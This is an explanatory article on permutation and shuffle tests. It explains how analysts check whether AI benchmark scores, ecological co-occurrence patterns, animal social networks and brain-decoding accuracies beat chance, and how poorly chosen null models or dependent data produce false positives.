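# Permutation and shuffle baselines for testing whether AI behaviour reflects genuine skill

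## What does a permutation test do?

A permutation test is a statistical method for judging whether a score reflects a real relationship between two things, such as a model's answers and the correct answers. The analyst randomly rearranges one of the two, which destroys any relationship between them, and computes the score again. Repeating this many times shows which scores arise without a relationship. If the real score is higher than nearly all of them, luck is a poor explanation for it. Statisticians developed the method in the 1930s. Geneticists and neuroscientists now use it routinely, as do people who evaluate AI systems, who often call it a "shuffle test".

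An AI model can score well on a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. A model that answers 76 of 100 questions correctly may have the skill, or it may give the most common answer most of the time. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a null model, which is a procedure that generates the results to expect if the skill were absent. Shuffling is one such procedure. It is simple to run, but its results are easy to misinterpret.

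### The procedure

The test has four steps.

1. Choose a test statistic, the single number (accuracy, say) to compute on both the real and the shuffled data.
2. Break one link by shuffling. For a benchmark, this can mean dealing the correct answers out to the questions at random while the model's answers stay where they are.
3. Compute the statistic on the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffle B times.
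4. Count how many of the B shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. Call that number b. Then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, meaning the link was never there. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as "significant" and reject the null hypothesis.

Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint from his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, gave the classic example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* points out that one cup would settle little, because a guess is right half the time. The experimenter therefore prepares eight cups, four each way, presents them in random order, and asks her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from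 eight, so someone without the ability has a 1 in 70 chance of getting all four right. Three right and one wrong comes up in 16 of the 70, and Fisher insisted on adding the perfect result, which makes 17 in 70, or 24 per cent. Step 4 counts every score "at least as high" because even a rare result isn't impressive if luck often produces one as good or better.

Anyone can list all the arrangements of eight cups, but 100 benchmark items, 80 of them "yes" and 20 "no", have more than 10^20 arrangements, so analysts draw a random sample of shuffles instead. The 1 in the formula stands for the real data. If the null hypothesis is true, the real arrangement is one more random arrangement, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores (ignoring ties) and has a 1/(B + 1) probability of ranking first. With B = 100, a model that beats every shuffle gets p = 1/101, or about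 0.0099, the lowest possible value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which proposes the same formula for tests on neural networks, gives a minimum of about 0.048 for 20 shuffles, barely under the usual 0.05 threshold.

Many published studies leave out the 1 and report b/B, which can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, imagined 30,000 genes, none with any real effect, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. About 30 genes would beat all their shuffles by luck and receive p = 0. No correction for the number of tests can remove these false positives (reports of an effect that is absent), because zero is below every threshold. Even in a single test, by their formula, an analyst who uses b/B with 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05 gets false positives 2 times in 21, nearly twice the intended 5%.

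With the 1 in place, a small B does no such harm. Phipson and Smyth note that it only reduces power, so the test produces more false negatives, missing effects that are present. The loss of power can be total. Suppose somebody compares 13 models in pairs, which makes 78 comparisons, and divides the 0.05 threshold by 78 to guard against lucky hits, giving a threshold of about 0.0006. With 100 shuffles per comparison, the test cannot reject anything. It needs at least 1,559 shuffles per comparison before a rejection is possible.

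(A technicality: random shuffles can repeat one another or reproduce the real data, so the formula errs slightly on the cautious side. For two groups of five and 100 shuffles, Phipson and Smyth computed an exact floor of 0.0080 where the formula gives 0.0099. For data sets of benchmark size the difference is negligible.)

### A model that is right 76 times out of 100

Take a benchmark of 100 yes/no items, of which 80 are truly "yes". A model answers "yes" 90 times and is right on 76 items. Its answers break down like this:

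| | Truly "yes" | Truly "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Model answers "no" | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Against coin-flipping the result looks overwhelming. A fair coin gets 76 or more out of 100 less than once in a million tries.

The test then shuffles the correct answers among the items. The model still answers "yes" 90 times and "yes" is still correct for 80 items, but the model's answers are now paired with the correct ones at random. The expected share of right answers is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so a model that answers "yes" this often without using the content of the questions averages 74 right, two fewer than the real score.

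Because both totals are fixed, the score depends only on how many of the ten "no" answers land on the 20 items that are truly "no". It is always 70 plus twice that number. A shuffle gets two of these right on average and the model got three, so the model's margin over the shuffled average comes from one extra correct "no". About 32 per cent of shuffles get three or more right, which matches or beats the model. If an analyst ran 100 shuffles and 32 of them reached 76, the p-value would be 33/101, or 0.33.

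The coin-flip comparison failed because it ignored base rates, which are how often each answer occurs, whatever the input. "Yes" is the right answer 80 per cent of the time and the model usually answers "yes", so it would often be right even if it ignored the input. Chance-corrected scores build a similar allowance for base rates into the metric itself. A program that always prints "yes" gets 80 right, more than the model does, but shuffling never changes its score, so every shuffle ties with it and p = 1. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this program from a model that answers "yes" 90 times and gets the same number right, but the permutation test would give that model a p of about 0.025.

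The original model may still have a little skill, and 100 items may be too few to reveal it. With 1,000 items in exactly the same proportions, the p-value would drop to about 0.01. Fisher made the same point about tea tasting. With eight cups, a single mix-up is enough to undermine the taster's claim, but with twelve cups, six of each kind, a taster can misplace one of each and guessing would do at least as well in only 37 of 924 arrangements, or about 4%. Failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that the data are compatible with it, and data from a small test are also compatible with a wide range of skill levels.

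### Exchangeability

The rank argument behind the formula requires exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, the rearranged data are as probable as the real data. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, proved that random shuffles keep false positives at or below the chosen rate if the null hypothesis implies exchangeability and the shuffles come from a suitable set, described below. The proof needs no other assumption about the data, such as a normal distribution. When scores tie often, as accuracies do, the test becomes somewhat conservative, meaning it rejects the null hypothesis less often than the threshold permits.

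Exchangeability can come from randomisation or from an assumption about sampling. In the tea experiment, the experimenter creates it by putting the cups in random order. Another of Fisher's examples, from 1936, compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. The analyst reshuffles all 200 heights between the two groups to see whether the real difference in average height stands out from the reshuffled differences. Nothing was randomised when the data were collected, so exchangeability rests on an assumption about how the men came into the sample. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, reserve the name "randomization test" for the tea case and "permutation test" for the heights, though usage in the literature is inconsistent. Most AI benchmarks resemble the heights example because nobody assigned the correct answers at random, so the evaluator has to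 argue for exchangeability.

A permutation test often fails when items come in groups of related questions. Suppose a test of 100 questions has ten questions about each of ten passages. If the correct answers within a passage tend to agree, and so do the model's answers, then scores due to luck vary as if there were about ten independent questions rather than 100. Shuffling the answers one at a time removes this grouping, so the shuffled scores vary far too little and ordinary luck looks statistically significant.

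A permutation test should swap only things that would be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. E. J. G. Pitman, who developed permutation tests alongside Fisher in the 1930s, illustrated this in *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference* with an experiment by Charles Darwin. Darwin compared the heights of 15 pairs of maize plants, each pair having one plant from a self-fertilised parent and one from a cross-fertilised parent. Pitman reasoned that if parentage has no effect, "cross-fertilised" is just a label, and the two plants in a pair can swap labels. Plants in different pots can't, because the soil in one pot may have been better. Swapping within pairs gives 2^15, or 32,768, equally likely labellings. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 of the 15 pairs, and under the null hypothesis a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, has probability 0.0074.

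*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, uses the same logic to check whether the models differ at all. It shuffles the model labels only among solutions to the same problem in the same programming language, so solutions to easy problems never swap labels with solutions to hard ones.

The set of allowed shuffles must also be a group in the mathematical sense: it includes the option of leaving everything in place, every shuffle in it can be undone by another in the set, and two shuffles in a row make a third that also belongs. Breaking this rule can make the test invalid. Suppose a model has to match 50 captions to 50 pictures, and the programmer, wanting a "real" shuffle, forbids any picture from keeping its own caption. Every shuffled score is then zero. A model that gets a single match right beats all the shuffles and gets the smallest possible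 p-value, although random matching gets at least one right about 63 per cent of the time. Hemerik and Goeman warn against a similar mistake, "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each group into the other. These look just as reasonable and also produce too many false positives.

### Finished outputs, whole pipelines and random parts

Researchers use "shuffle baseline" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

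Shuffling finished outputs, as in the 100-item example, takes the least compute because the model doesn't have to run again. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, did this for MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images, chosen so that nobody can answer them without looking. They ran three vision-language models on the questions with the images and again without. On 20.2 per cent of the questions, the models' average accuracy was the same both times. Accuracies can tie by luck, so this doesn't show that a fifth of the benchmark can be answered without the images. When the researchers shuffled the no-image scores across questions, moving all three models' scores together, 17.0 per cent of the questions still tied. None of their 999 shuffles reached 20.2 per cent, so p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 shuffles. That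 leaves an excess of 3.2 percentage points to explain.

Shuffling outputs is not enough when the system was fitted to the same answers used to score it. A flexible classifier can memorise its training labels, and its predictions will then match those labels far better than any shuffled version, even if the labels are pure noise. The test should instead shuffle the data first and then rerun the entire procedure, including training and selection, to measure how high it scores when the inputs carry no information about the labels. Ojala and Garriga (2010) describe this use of permuted labels for classifiers in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*. In a recent application, *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026), the researchers scrambled the input features, left the human ratings alone, retrained the same regression models and evaluated them with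 the same four-fold cross-validation. The same rule covers choices that people make by hand. If somebody tried 20 prompts and reported the best, each shuffle has to include picking the best of 20.

Rerunning the analysis on shuffled data also shows what chance looks like on an unfamiliar scale. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) studied how people and GPT models tell human-written text from machine-written text, and reran its text classifier on 1,000 shuffles to find the classifier's chance level. It also used an index of how far judges rely on features that distinguish the two sources. People trying to pick the human answer from a pair that included one by GPT-5 had an index of 0.572, with a p-value of 0.320. Chance on this index is evidently far from zero, so a value that looks respectable may not be distinguishable from chance.

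A third approach, the random-network baseline, leaves the data unchanged and applies the same method to a network of the same architecture with some or all of its weights random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this beside label shuffling as one of several null models for the same p-value formula, and adds that different nulls answer different questions. We already know that a trained network isn't a random one, so the null hypothesis is false as a description of the network. The analyst is testing whether the trained network's score is any better than a random network would have produced.

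### What a rejection rules out

Rejecting a null hypothesis rules out only that hypothesis. The model's score of 76 out of 100 decisively rules out fair coin flipping, but it doesn't show that the model has skill.

Fisher recognised that something other than skill could produce a perfect score. Suppose all the milk-first cups had sugar in them and none of the others did. The woman could sort the cups perfectly by sweetness, even if she couldn't taste whether the milk or the tea went in first. She would then only have to guess which group was milk-first, so her chance of a perfect score would be 1 in 2 instead of the 1 in 70 that the test assumes. Sugar is a confound in this example, meaning a cause other than the skill being tested that can produce the same score.

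AI benchmarks contain many confounds. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test tends to be the longest, a program that always picks the longest option will score higher on the real answer key than on any shuffled version, because shuffling breaks the link between length and correctness along with every other link between questions and answers. A null model that removes an ordinary confound together with the skill is a weak null, and beating it is little evidence of skill. Running more shuffles lowers the smallest p-value the test can produce, but it doesn't control for the confound.

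Pitman explained the logic as a detective story. The suspects are various natural causes and the statistician, who is accused of faking an effect by tying irrelevant labels on things. Pitman wrote, "The null hypothesis is that the statistician is guilty." A significant result acquits the statistician and "fastens the crime on one or more of the other actors", but it doesn't show which.

The MMStar audit shows how much a permutation test can leave open even after it rejects chance. Degtiarev and colleagues report p = 0.001 and claim only that ties, the questions where the image made no difference, occur more often than the models' overall accuracies would produce by chance. The result doesn't establish that models answer some questions from the text alone. Of the 303 ties, all three models got the same 164 wrong both with and without the image, and only 26 were questions that all three got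 right without it. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect either, since with 1,500 questions an excess of 3.2 points is enough to reach the lowest value the test can give.

A permutation test is more informative when its null hypothesis is more specific. Besides permuting labels, Ojala and Garriga proposed permuting each feature separately among examples of the same class. Each feature alone still predicts the class as well as before, but the shuffling removes the relations between features within a class. If a classifier does no better on the real data than on these shuffles, it may have found real structure, but the test gives no evidence that it uses those relations.

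## Why did ecologists disagree about null models?

Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about how specific a null hypothesis should be. The argument began over birds in the Bismarck Archipelago, off New Guinea. In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond described pairs of species there for which some islands had one species, some had the other, and none had both. He called this a "checkerboard" distribution and explained it by competition between species.

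In 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff asked how many checkerboards, pairs of species that never share an island, would occur without competition. Rare species often occupy different islands by chance. If two species each live on two of 20 islands, chosen at random, there is an 81 per cent chance that they share none. Connor and Simberloff shuffled the species lists of real islands, found that the shuffled patterns often resembled the real ones, and concluded that nobody could infer competition from the patterns. In *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, Gotelli (2000) wrote that the debate had "no end in sight".

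The data in this dispute take the form of a presence-absence matrix. It has a row for each species and a column for each island, with 1 where the species lives on the island and 0 where it doesn't. A row total is the number of islands a species occupies, and a column total is the number of species on an island. (AI benchmark results fit the same format, with models as rows, questions as columns and 1 for a right answer.)

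Connor and Simberloff's shuffle kept every row total and every column total. Ecologists call this the fixed-fixed null model, a type of constrained shuffle, which keeps chosen features of the data fixed. Some islands support more species than others, and some species are more widespread than others. Connor and Simberloff wanted their random islands to keep these differences because both could arise without any competition.

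### One swap on a small matrix

Suppose four species live on four islands, with two species on each island and each species on two islands. The table shows the matrix before and after one swap, with the swapped cells in bold.

| Species | Islands 1–4, before | Islands 1–4, after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 **1 0** 0 | 1 **0 1** 0 |
| B | 0 **0 1** 1 | 0 **1 0** 1 |
| C | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| D | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
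| Species per island | 2 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 2 |

The swap finds two rows and two columns whose four cells are 10 over 01 and changes them to 01 over 10. Species A moves from island 2 to island 3, and B moves from island 3 to island 2. The row and column totals stay the same, but the number of species pairs that never share an island falls from four of the six (A–B, A–D, B–C and C–D) to two (A–B and C–D).

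Kallio (2016) notes in *Properties of Fixed-Fixed Models and Alternatives in Presence-Absence Data Analysis* that repeated swaps can reach every matrix with the same row and column totals. Here there are 90 such matrices. In 18 of them, four pairs of species never occur together, and in the other 72, only two pairs never do. The original matrix is one of the 18, so its p-value is 18/90 = 0.20, even though it has as many of these pairs as the totals allow.

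If the column totals can vary, each species still gets two islands at random, but an island can end up with four species or none. That allows 6^4 = 1,296 arrangements, and the same 18 are the only ones in which four pairs never meet, so p = 18/1,296, or about 0.014. The data and the test statistic haven't changed. The p-value fell because the even spread of species, two to every island, now counts as part of the pattern to be explained, whereas the fixed-fixed null holds it constant.

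If a program making these swaps picks two rows and two columns that don't form a checkerboard block, it has to leave the matrix unchanged and count the attempt as a step. If it counts only successful swaps, it will visit matrices that allow many swaps too often. In this example, each of the 18 matrices allows 16 swaps and each of the other 72 allows 12, so the program would spend 25 per cent of its steps on the 18 and report p = 0.25 instead of 0.20.

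The C score (short for "checkerboard score"), a popular test statistic, is the number of available swaps divided by the number of species pairs. If two species live on S₁ and S₂ islands and share Q of them, the pair contributes (S₁ − Q)(S₂ − Q) swaps. The C score registers partial avoidance, whereas a count of checkerboard pairs includes only species that never share an island, so a sighting of one stray bird can remove a pair from the count.

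### The same islands, different verdicts

Connor and Simberloff had already tried two null models in a 1978 study of the plants and birds of the Galápagos. In one, every species was equally likely to colonise. In the other, species differed in how well they dispersed and persisted. Neither model adequately explained how similar the islands' species lists were.

In research on nestedness, the result depended on the choice of null model. A matrix recording which species live on which islands is nested if the species on islands with fewer species are a subset of those on islands with more. In 1993 Wirt Atmar and Bruce Patterson proposed that this pattern arises because species die out in a predictable order. Their null model scattered species over the islands without constraint. *Statistical challenges in null model analysis* (Gotelli and Ulrich, 2012) reports that most real matrices are significantly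 nested by that standard, but only about 10 per cent are if the shuffle keeps row and column totals. Much of the apparent nestedness may therefore come from some islands being more habitable and some species more common, rather than from orderly extinction.

The 10 per cent figure may be too low, though. Kallio points out that a perfectly nested matrix contains no checkerboard blocks, so no swap is possible. The only "shuffled" matrix is the real one, so p = 1 and the fixed-fixed null can't detect the most extreme form of nestedness.

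Gotelli used 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands to show how the null model and the statistic interact. The table gives the average over 1,000 shuffles and the p-value for more avoidance than expected.

| What the shuffle keeps | Checkerboard pairs (real value 91) | C score (real value 3.79) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of presences | 71.2, p = 0.001 | 7.21, p = 1.000 |
| Row totals | 94.9, p = 0.873 | 2.93, p < 0.001 |
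| Row and column totals | 89.3, p = 0.239 | 2.75, p < 0.001 |

Counting checkerboards and comparing the count with the free shuffle gives strong apparent evidence of avoidance. With the fixed-fixed null, the checkerboard count no longer shows this evidence, but the C score does. The free shuffle is misleading because it places every finch species on about three islands, while real species range from those found on a single island to widespread ones. The single-island species form checkerboards with almost every other species, so comparison with the free shuffle makes their rarity look like avoidance.

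### Can competition hide in the totals?

Critics of the fixed-fixed null said it was circular. Peter Grant and Ian Abbott made the objection in 1980, and Robert Colwell and David Winkler developed it in 1984 under the name "Narcissus effect". If competition makes a species rare, or leaves an island with few species, the totals already contain the effect of competition, and a shuffle that preserves the totals copies that effect into every random matrix. The real matrix may then look ordinary beside the random ones even though competition shaped it. In the four-island example, if competition limits each island to two species, the fixed-fixed null discards that evidence, and p rises from 0.014 to 0.20.

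Connor and Simberloff's side argued from parsimony that if a model without competition can produce the pattern, the pattern alone gives no reason to believe in competition. This is a good reply to anyone who treats checkerboards as proof of competition, but it doesn't show that competition is absent.

Gotelli conceded that the totals might already reflect competition, but he gave several answers to this objection. One is that statisticians also fix both totals in ordinary contingency tables, as the shuffle did in the 100-item benchmark example. Another is that an ecologist who suspects that competition shapes the column totals can test for it separately with the variance ratio. This ratio compares how much the number of species varies between islands with how much it would vary if species settled independently. Competition for limited space should make the number unusually even, and in the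 four-island example the ratio is zero, the lowest possible value. The test needs a shuffle that lets column totals vary, because under the fixed-fixed null every shuffle has the same ratio as the real data.

A hypothesis about how many species an island holds needs a different null model from one about which species live together. This distinction seems like the right answer to the circularity objection for column totals (the number of species on each island). It works less well for row totals (the number of islands each species occupies), because a species can be rare for many reasons that the matrix doesn't record.

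Diamond and Michael Gilpin also objected that a single score for the whole matrix can hide strong competition between a few pairs of species, because it averages them with hundreds of pairs that don't interact. But testing each pair separately can produce false positives. Fifty species make 1,225 pairs, and Gotelli and Ulrich calculate that about 12 of them will look significant at the 1 per cent level by chance.

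### Testing the null models on artificial data

Ecologists can't tell which null model is best from real island data, because nobody knows how much structure those matrices contain. Gotelli and Ulrich recommend first testing every combination of null model and statistic on artificial matrices. These should include random matrices to check for false positives and matrices with a known pattern to check for false negatives.

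In 2000, Gotelli tested nine null models on random matrices, which he built from the finch data using four methods. Each model treated the row totals in one of three ways (fixed, ignored, or used as weights) and the column totals likewise. He counted rejections at the 5 per cent level in either tail, so a sound test should reject about 10 per cent of the matrices. With the C score, the free shuffle rejected 76 per cent. Fixing only the column totals gave 77 per cent, fixing only the row totals gave 8 per cent, and fixing both (the fixed-fixed null) gave 10 per cent.

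So it matters a lot whether a shuffle preserves how common each species is. Gotelli's abstract goes too far, though, in calling all three null models with fixed row totals "invulnerable" to false positives. The one that weights islands by their number of species rejected 27 per cent of random matrices when used with the C score.

These error rates also depend on how "random" is defined. Three of the four recipes kept the finches' row totals, so a null model that ignores row totals was bound to do badly. If the free shuffle rejected the expected 10 per cent of matrices made by its own recipe, it must have rejected about 98 per cent of the others. A critic who thinks competition made some finches rare could object that those test matrices aren't free of competition either. The exercise can identify which null models lead researchers to mistake rarity for avoidance, but it can't explain why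 a species is rare.

To test for false negatives, Gotelli used a matrix that Diamond and Gilpin had put forward as an obvious case of structure, with 20 species, 20 sites and 100 perfect checkerboard pairs out of a possible 190. He then scrambled it a little at a time. The C score with the fixed-fixed null stayed significant until he had rearranged about half of the cells. This is good evidence against the claim that fixing the totals always hides competition. Fixing them discards some evidence, but a matrix of that size has plenty left.

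Small matrices have few arrangements with the same totals. With three species and three islands there are at most six, so p can never fall below 1/6. In *The Influence of Matrix Size on Statistical Properties...*, Lavender, Schamp and Lamb (2016) generated 10,000 random matrices for each of many sizes and tested them with the fixed-fixed null and the C score. They report false positive rates of 10 to 20 per cent for "inclusive" p-values, which count shuffles that tie with the real data, and mostly below 5 per cent for "exclusive" ones, which don't.

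Taken literally, this can't be right, because counting ties can only raise a p-value and so should make false positives rarer. The numbers would make sense if the inclusive version counted ties in favour of a finding. Shuffles of a small matrix tie so often that the rule for ties can determine the result. Lavender and colleagues advise using these tests only with ten or more species, to avoid missing real patterns.

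Large matrices can produce false positives for a different reason. Gotelli and Ulrich took a random matrix of 20 species and five sites, which showed no significant pattern, and pasted five copies of it side by side. Tested against the fixed-fixed null, the larger matrix showed highly significant avoidance, with p below 0.001. Wildlife maps that divide a region into adjoining squares contain similar repetition, because neighbouring squares tend to have the same species. Treating those squares as independent is the same mistake as shuffling benchmark questions one at a time when they come in groups.

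### Was Diamond right?

*Species Co-occurrence* (Gotelli and McCabe, 2002) tested Diamond's predictions on 96 published matrices, using the fixed-fixed null that his critics had favoured. Most of the people who collected the data weren't studying competition, which makes it less likely that they had picked places where it was strong. Averaged across the matrices, the C score was 2.63 standard deviations above the mean of each matrix's shuffles, and the number of checkerboard pairs was 1.25 above. Diamond had also predicted that islands would contain fewer distinct combinations of species than expected by chance, and the number of combinations was 0.63 standard deviations below the mean.

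Gotelli and McCabe say these results "settle a long-standing controversy" about the pattern, but they don't say the same about its cause. Two species may occupy different sites because one needs forest and the other needs grassland, or because they evolved in different places and never spread. Keeping the totals fixed doesn't control for these confounds. Diamond was right that species share sites less often than chance predicts but, as Connor and Simberloff correctly argued, this isn't enough to establish competition.

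Separating the causes takes information from outside the matrix, such as island size or shared ancestry. Bramon Mora, Dalla Riva and Stouffer (2019), in *Unmasking structural patterns in incidence matrices*, use this information to adjust the probability of each swap. They also run a "misinformed" version with the information scrambled, to check that any improvement comes from the information itself and not from the extra flexibility.

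There is also some doubt about whether the fixed-fixed null is as cautious as both sides assumed. Kallio compared it with a looser model, the Rasch model, which preserves the totals only on average. It fills each cell independently, and the probability of a 1 in row i and column j is

p_ij = exp(λ_j + μ_i) / (1 + exp(λ_j + μ_i))

where μ_i reflects how common the species is and λ_j how rich the site is. (The model comes from psychometrics, where the rows can be people and the columns exam questions.) One of Kallio's data sets was the birds of Vanuatu, formerly the New Hebrides, which Connor and Simberloff had used in 1979. The real matrix had 25 strong positive correlations between species. The fixed-fixed shuffles had a median of 7, giving p = 0.001, while the Rasch matrices had a median of 12, giving p = 0.042. On a set of fossil mammals the two null models disagreed outright about whether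 the species fell into two clusters, with p = 0.001 for fixed-fixed and 0.562 for Rasch.

Kallio calls the fixed-fixed p-values "unreasonably optimistic". They may be, but the comparison used real data, where nobody knows the right answer, so it doesn't show which p-value to trust. It does show that adding constraints doesn't always make a test more conservative.

### A good shuffle for the wrong question

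Biologists later applied the checkerboard swap to animal societies as well as islands. They record which animals they see together and make a matrix with groups as rows and individual animals as columns. Swaps preserve the size of each group and the number of times each animal was seen. In 1998 Lars Bejder and colleagues introduced this as a test of whether animals choose their companions or mix at random, and it suits that purpose well.

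Other researchers then used the same swap to test whether a trait, such as age or personality, predicts how well connected an animal is. Weiss, Franks and colleagues (2020), in *Common datastream permutations of animal social network data are not appropriate...*, checked this use of the swap with 200 simulated populations. Some animals preferred larger groups than others, and each animal received a random trait value unrelated to its social life. A test at the 5 per cent level should have produced about 10 false positives, but the swap test produced 87, a rate of 43.5 per cent. In another 200 simulations, which tested whether animals with similar traits associate more, the rate was 41 per cent.

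The swaps remove the differences in sociability along with any link to the trait. In the shuffled data all the animals are about equally connected, so no trait can have a steep relationship with connectedness. In the real data the animals differ a lot, so even a random trait often has a steeper slope than it does in nearly all the shuffles. Collecting more observations raised the false positive rate. Using t-values, which partly adjust for the difference in spread, lowered the two rates to 28 and 21 per cent, still far too high.

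Weiss and colleagues stress that the permutation correctly tests whether animals mix at random. The animals do not, so the test rejects that hypothesis. Researchers go wrong when they take the rejection as evidence about the trait. A more suitable null model keeps the network fixed and shuffles the traits among the animals, which biologists call a node-label permutation. On the same simulated data, it gave false positives 7 and 6 per cent of the time.

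Shuffling the traits has its own weakness when observers miss some animals more than others. In *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, Farine and Carter (2021) consider a species in which observers often overlook females. Females will then seem less connected than males even if the sexes are equally sociable. Shuffling the sex labels breaks the link between sex and sociability, but it also breaks the link between sex and being overlooked, so the test can give a significant result that comes only from the observers' bias. Shuffling is therefore a weak null for this question, whereas checkerboard swaps preserve how often observers saw each animal.

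Farine and Carter therefore combine the two methods in a "double permutation". They first run the swaps and subtract each animal's median connectedness in the swapped data from its real connectedness. The difference is the part of its connectedness that sighting frequency and other preserved features don't explain. They then shuffle these differences among the animals to test for a link with the trait. In simulations where the swaps alone gave more than 30 per cent false positives, the double permutation gave 5 per cent. Farine and Carter call it an imperfect solution, and the argument has continued. In *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis do not control for non-independence*, Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022) challenge a more basic reason for using permutations on networks, the belief that they account for the dependence between animals whose connections overlap.

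## When does shuffling mislead on brain recordings?

Dependence causes a similar problem in neuroscience. Successive moments in a brain recording resemble each other, and so does the activity of neighbouring neurons, so a shuffle can easily destroy these similarities as well as the link under test. The problem often arises in decoding, where a classifier uses brain activity to predict what a person saw, did or imagined. If it does better than chance, researchers conclude that the activity carries information about the stimulus or the action.

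### How high is chance?

Decoding studies usually estimate accuracy by cross-validation. The analyst splits the trials into, for example, ten parts, trains the classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. In the leave-one-out version, each test set is a single trial.

Guessing between two equally common classes gives 50 per cent accuracy on average, but in a small sample a classifier with nothing to learn can score much higher by chance. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) tested three common types of classifier on 100 sets of random noise with arbitrary labels. In the smaller sets, accuracy sometimes reached 70 per cent with two classes and 50 per cent with four. Changing the number of cross-validation folds or repeating the cross-validation did little to prevent this. The same thing happened with real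 recordings from the seconds before a stimulus appeared, when there was nothing to decode.

Guessing by coin flip gets 14 or more out of 20 trials right almost 6 per cent of the time, so these scores are unsurprising. Combrisson and Jerbi provide significance thresholds from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in independent coin flips. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, accuracy on a two-class task must exceed 70 per cent with 20 trials, 58 per cent with 100 and 53.6 per cent with 500.

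The binomial test assumes that predictions are independent, but cross-validated predictions are not, because their training sets overlap. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, classified 10,000 random data sets at each of several sizes. At the 5 per cent level, the binomial test gave 8 to 10 per cent false positives with leave-one-out cross-validation. With two-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, it gave at most 1 per cent, which made it far too strict. The permutation test stayed at 4 or 5 per cent throughout, because each shuffle went through the same cross-validation as the real data.

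The choice of test can affect a diagnosis. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed EEG (scalp recordings of electrical activity) from 16 patients with severe brain damage. The patients had to count how often they heard one of four words, and a classifier predicted the word from the EEG. Following the instruction would be evidence of consciousness. Over 14 trials, the classifier's accuracy was 50, 50 and 57 per cent for three patients, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. All three results were significant by the binomial test, but the permutation test gave p-values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, leaving only one significant. Among 16 patients, luck alone would produce about one significant result.

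In their other data set, from 29 people with and without Parkinson's disease, the binomial test was stricter than the permutation test. An accuracy of 62 per cent was significant by permutation but fell short of the binomial threshold of 66 per cent. Another analysis of the same people scored 14 per cent, or about four right out of 29. Guessing by coin flip would score that low only about once in 20,000 tries, which is another sign that these accuracies don't behave like coin flips.

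A valid test can still miss a real effect. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) shows that a test based on classification accuracy can be weaker at detecting a difference between two groups than a test designed for that purpose.

### Selecting features before the shuffle

The permutation test has this advantage only if the analyst reruns the whole pipeline on every shuffle. With brain data, it is tempting not to rerun the first step, feature selection, which picks the measurements the classifier will use. In *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016) had 19,900 measurements of brain connectivity for each of 154 people, half of them with autism.

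Suppose a smaller study has 20 people, ten of them patients, and 1,000 yes/no measurements that are all coin flips. There is a 72 per cent chance that at least one measurement matches the diagnosis in 17 or more people. An analyst who picks a measurement with 17 matches, shuffles the diagnoses and rescores only that measurement will get a p-value of about 0.003. If the analyst instead picks the best of the 1,000 measurements again after each shuffle, about 72 per cent of the shuffles will produce a best match of 17 or more people, so the p-value will be about 0.72.

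Rerunning the whole analysis, including selection, on each shuffle keeps the p-value valid even if selection used the test data, because the leak inflates the shuffled scores too. But the accuracy itself is still inflated, so Noirhomme and colleagues say selection should happen inside the cross-validation loop, where it can use only the training data.

The main obstacle to permutation testing is the computation it requires. *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis* calls it perhaps the most elegant option but reports that rerunning the feature selection often enough was impractical. Permutation testing is feasible with smaller pipelines. In *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing*, Lai, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier can tell from sleepers' EEG whether they were given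 an odour or an odourless control. For each participant and condition, they ran five rounds of five-part cross-validation on each of 1,000 shuffles.

The shuffle must also match the study's design. *Multivariate decoding of cerebral blood flow measures* compared scans of the same people before and after surgery, so it permuted the labels person by person instead of scan by scan.

### Neurons that follow the price of cryptocurrency

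In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer satirised a common error by reporting that 70 per cent of neurons in recordings from mouse brains correlated with the price of cryptocurrency (The Transmitter, *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*). Two unrelated signals that both drift slowly often rise or fall together by chance. The statistician Udny Yule named these "nonsense correlations" in 1926, after finding one between mortality and the share of marriages held in the Church of England.

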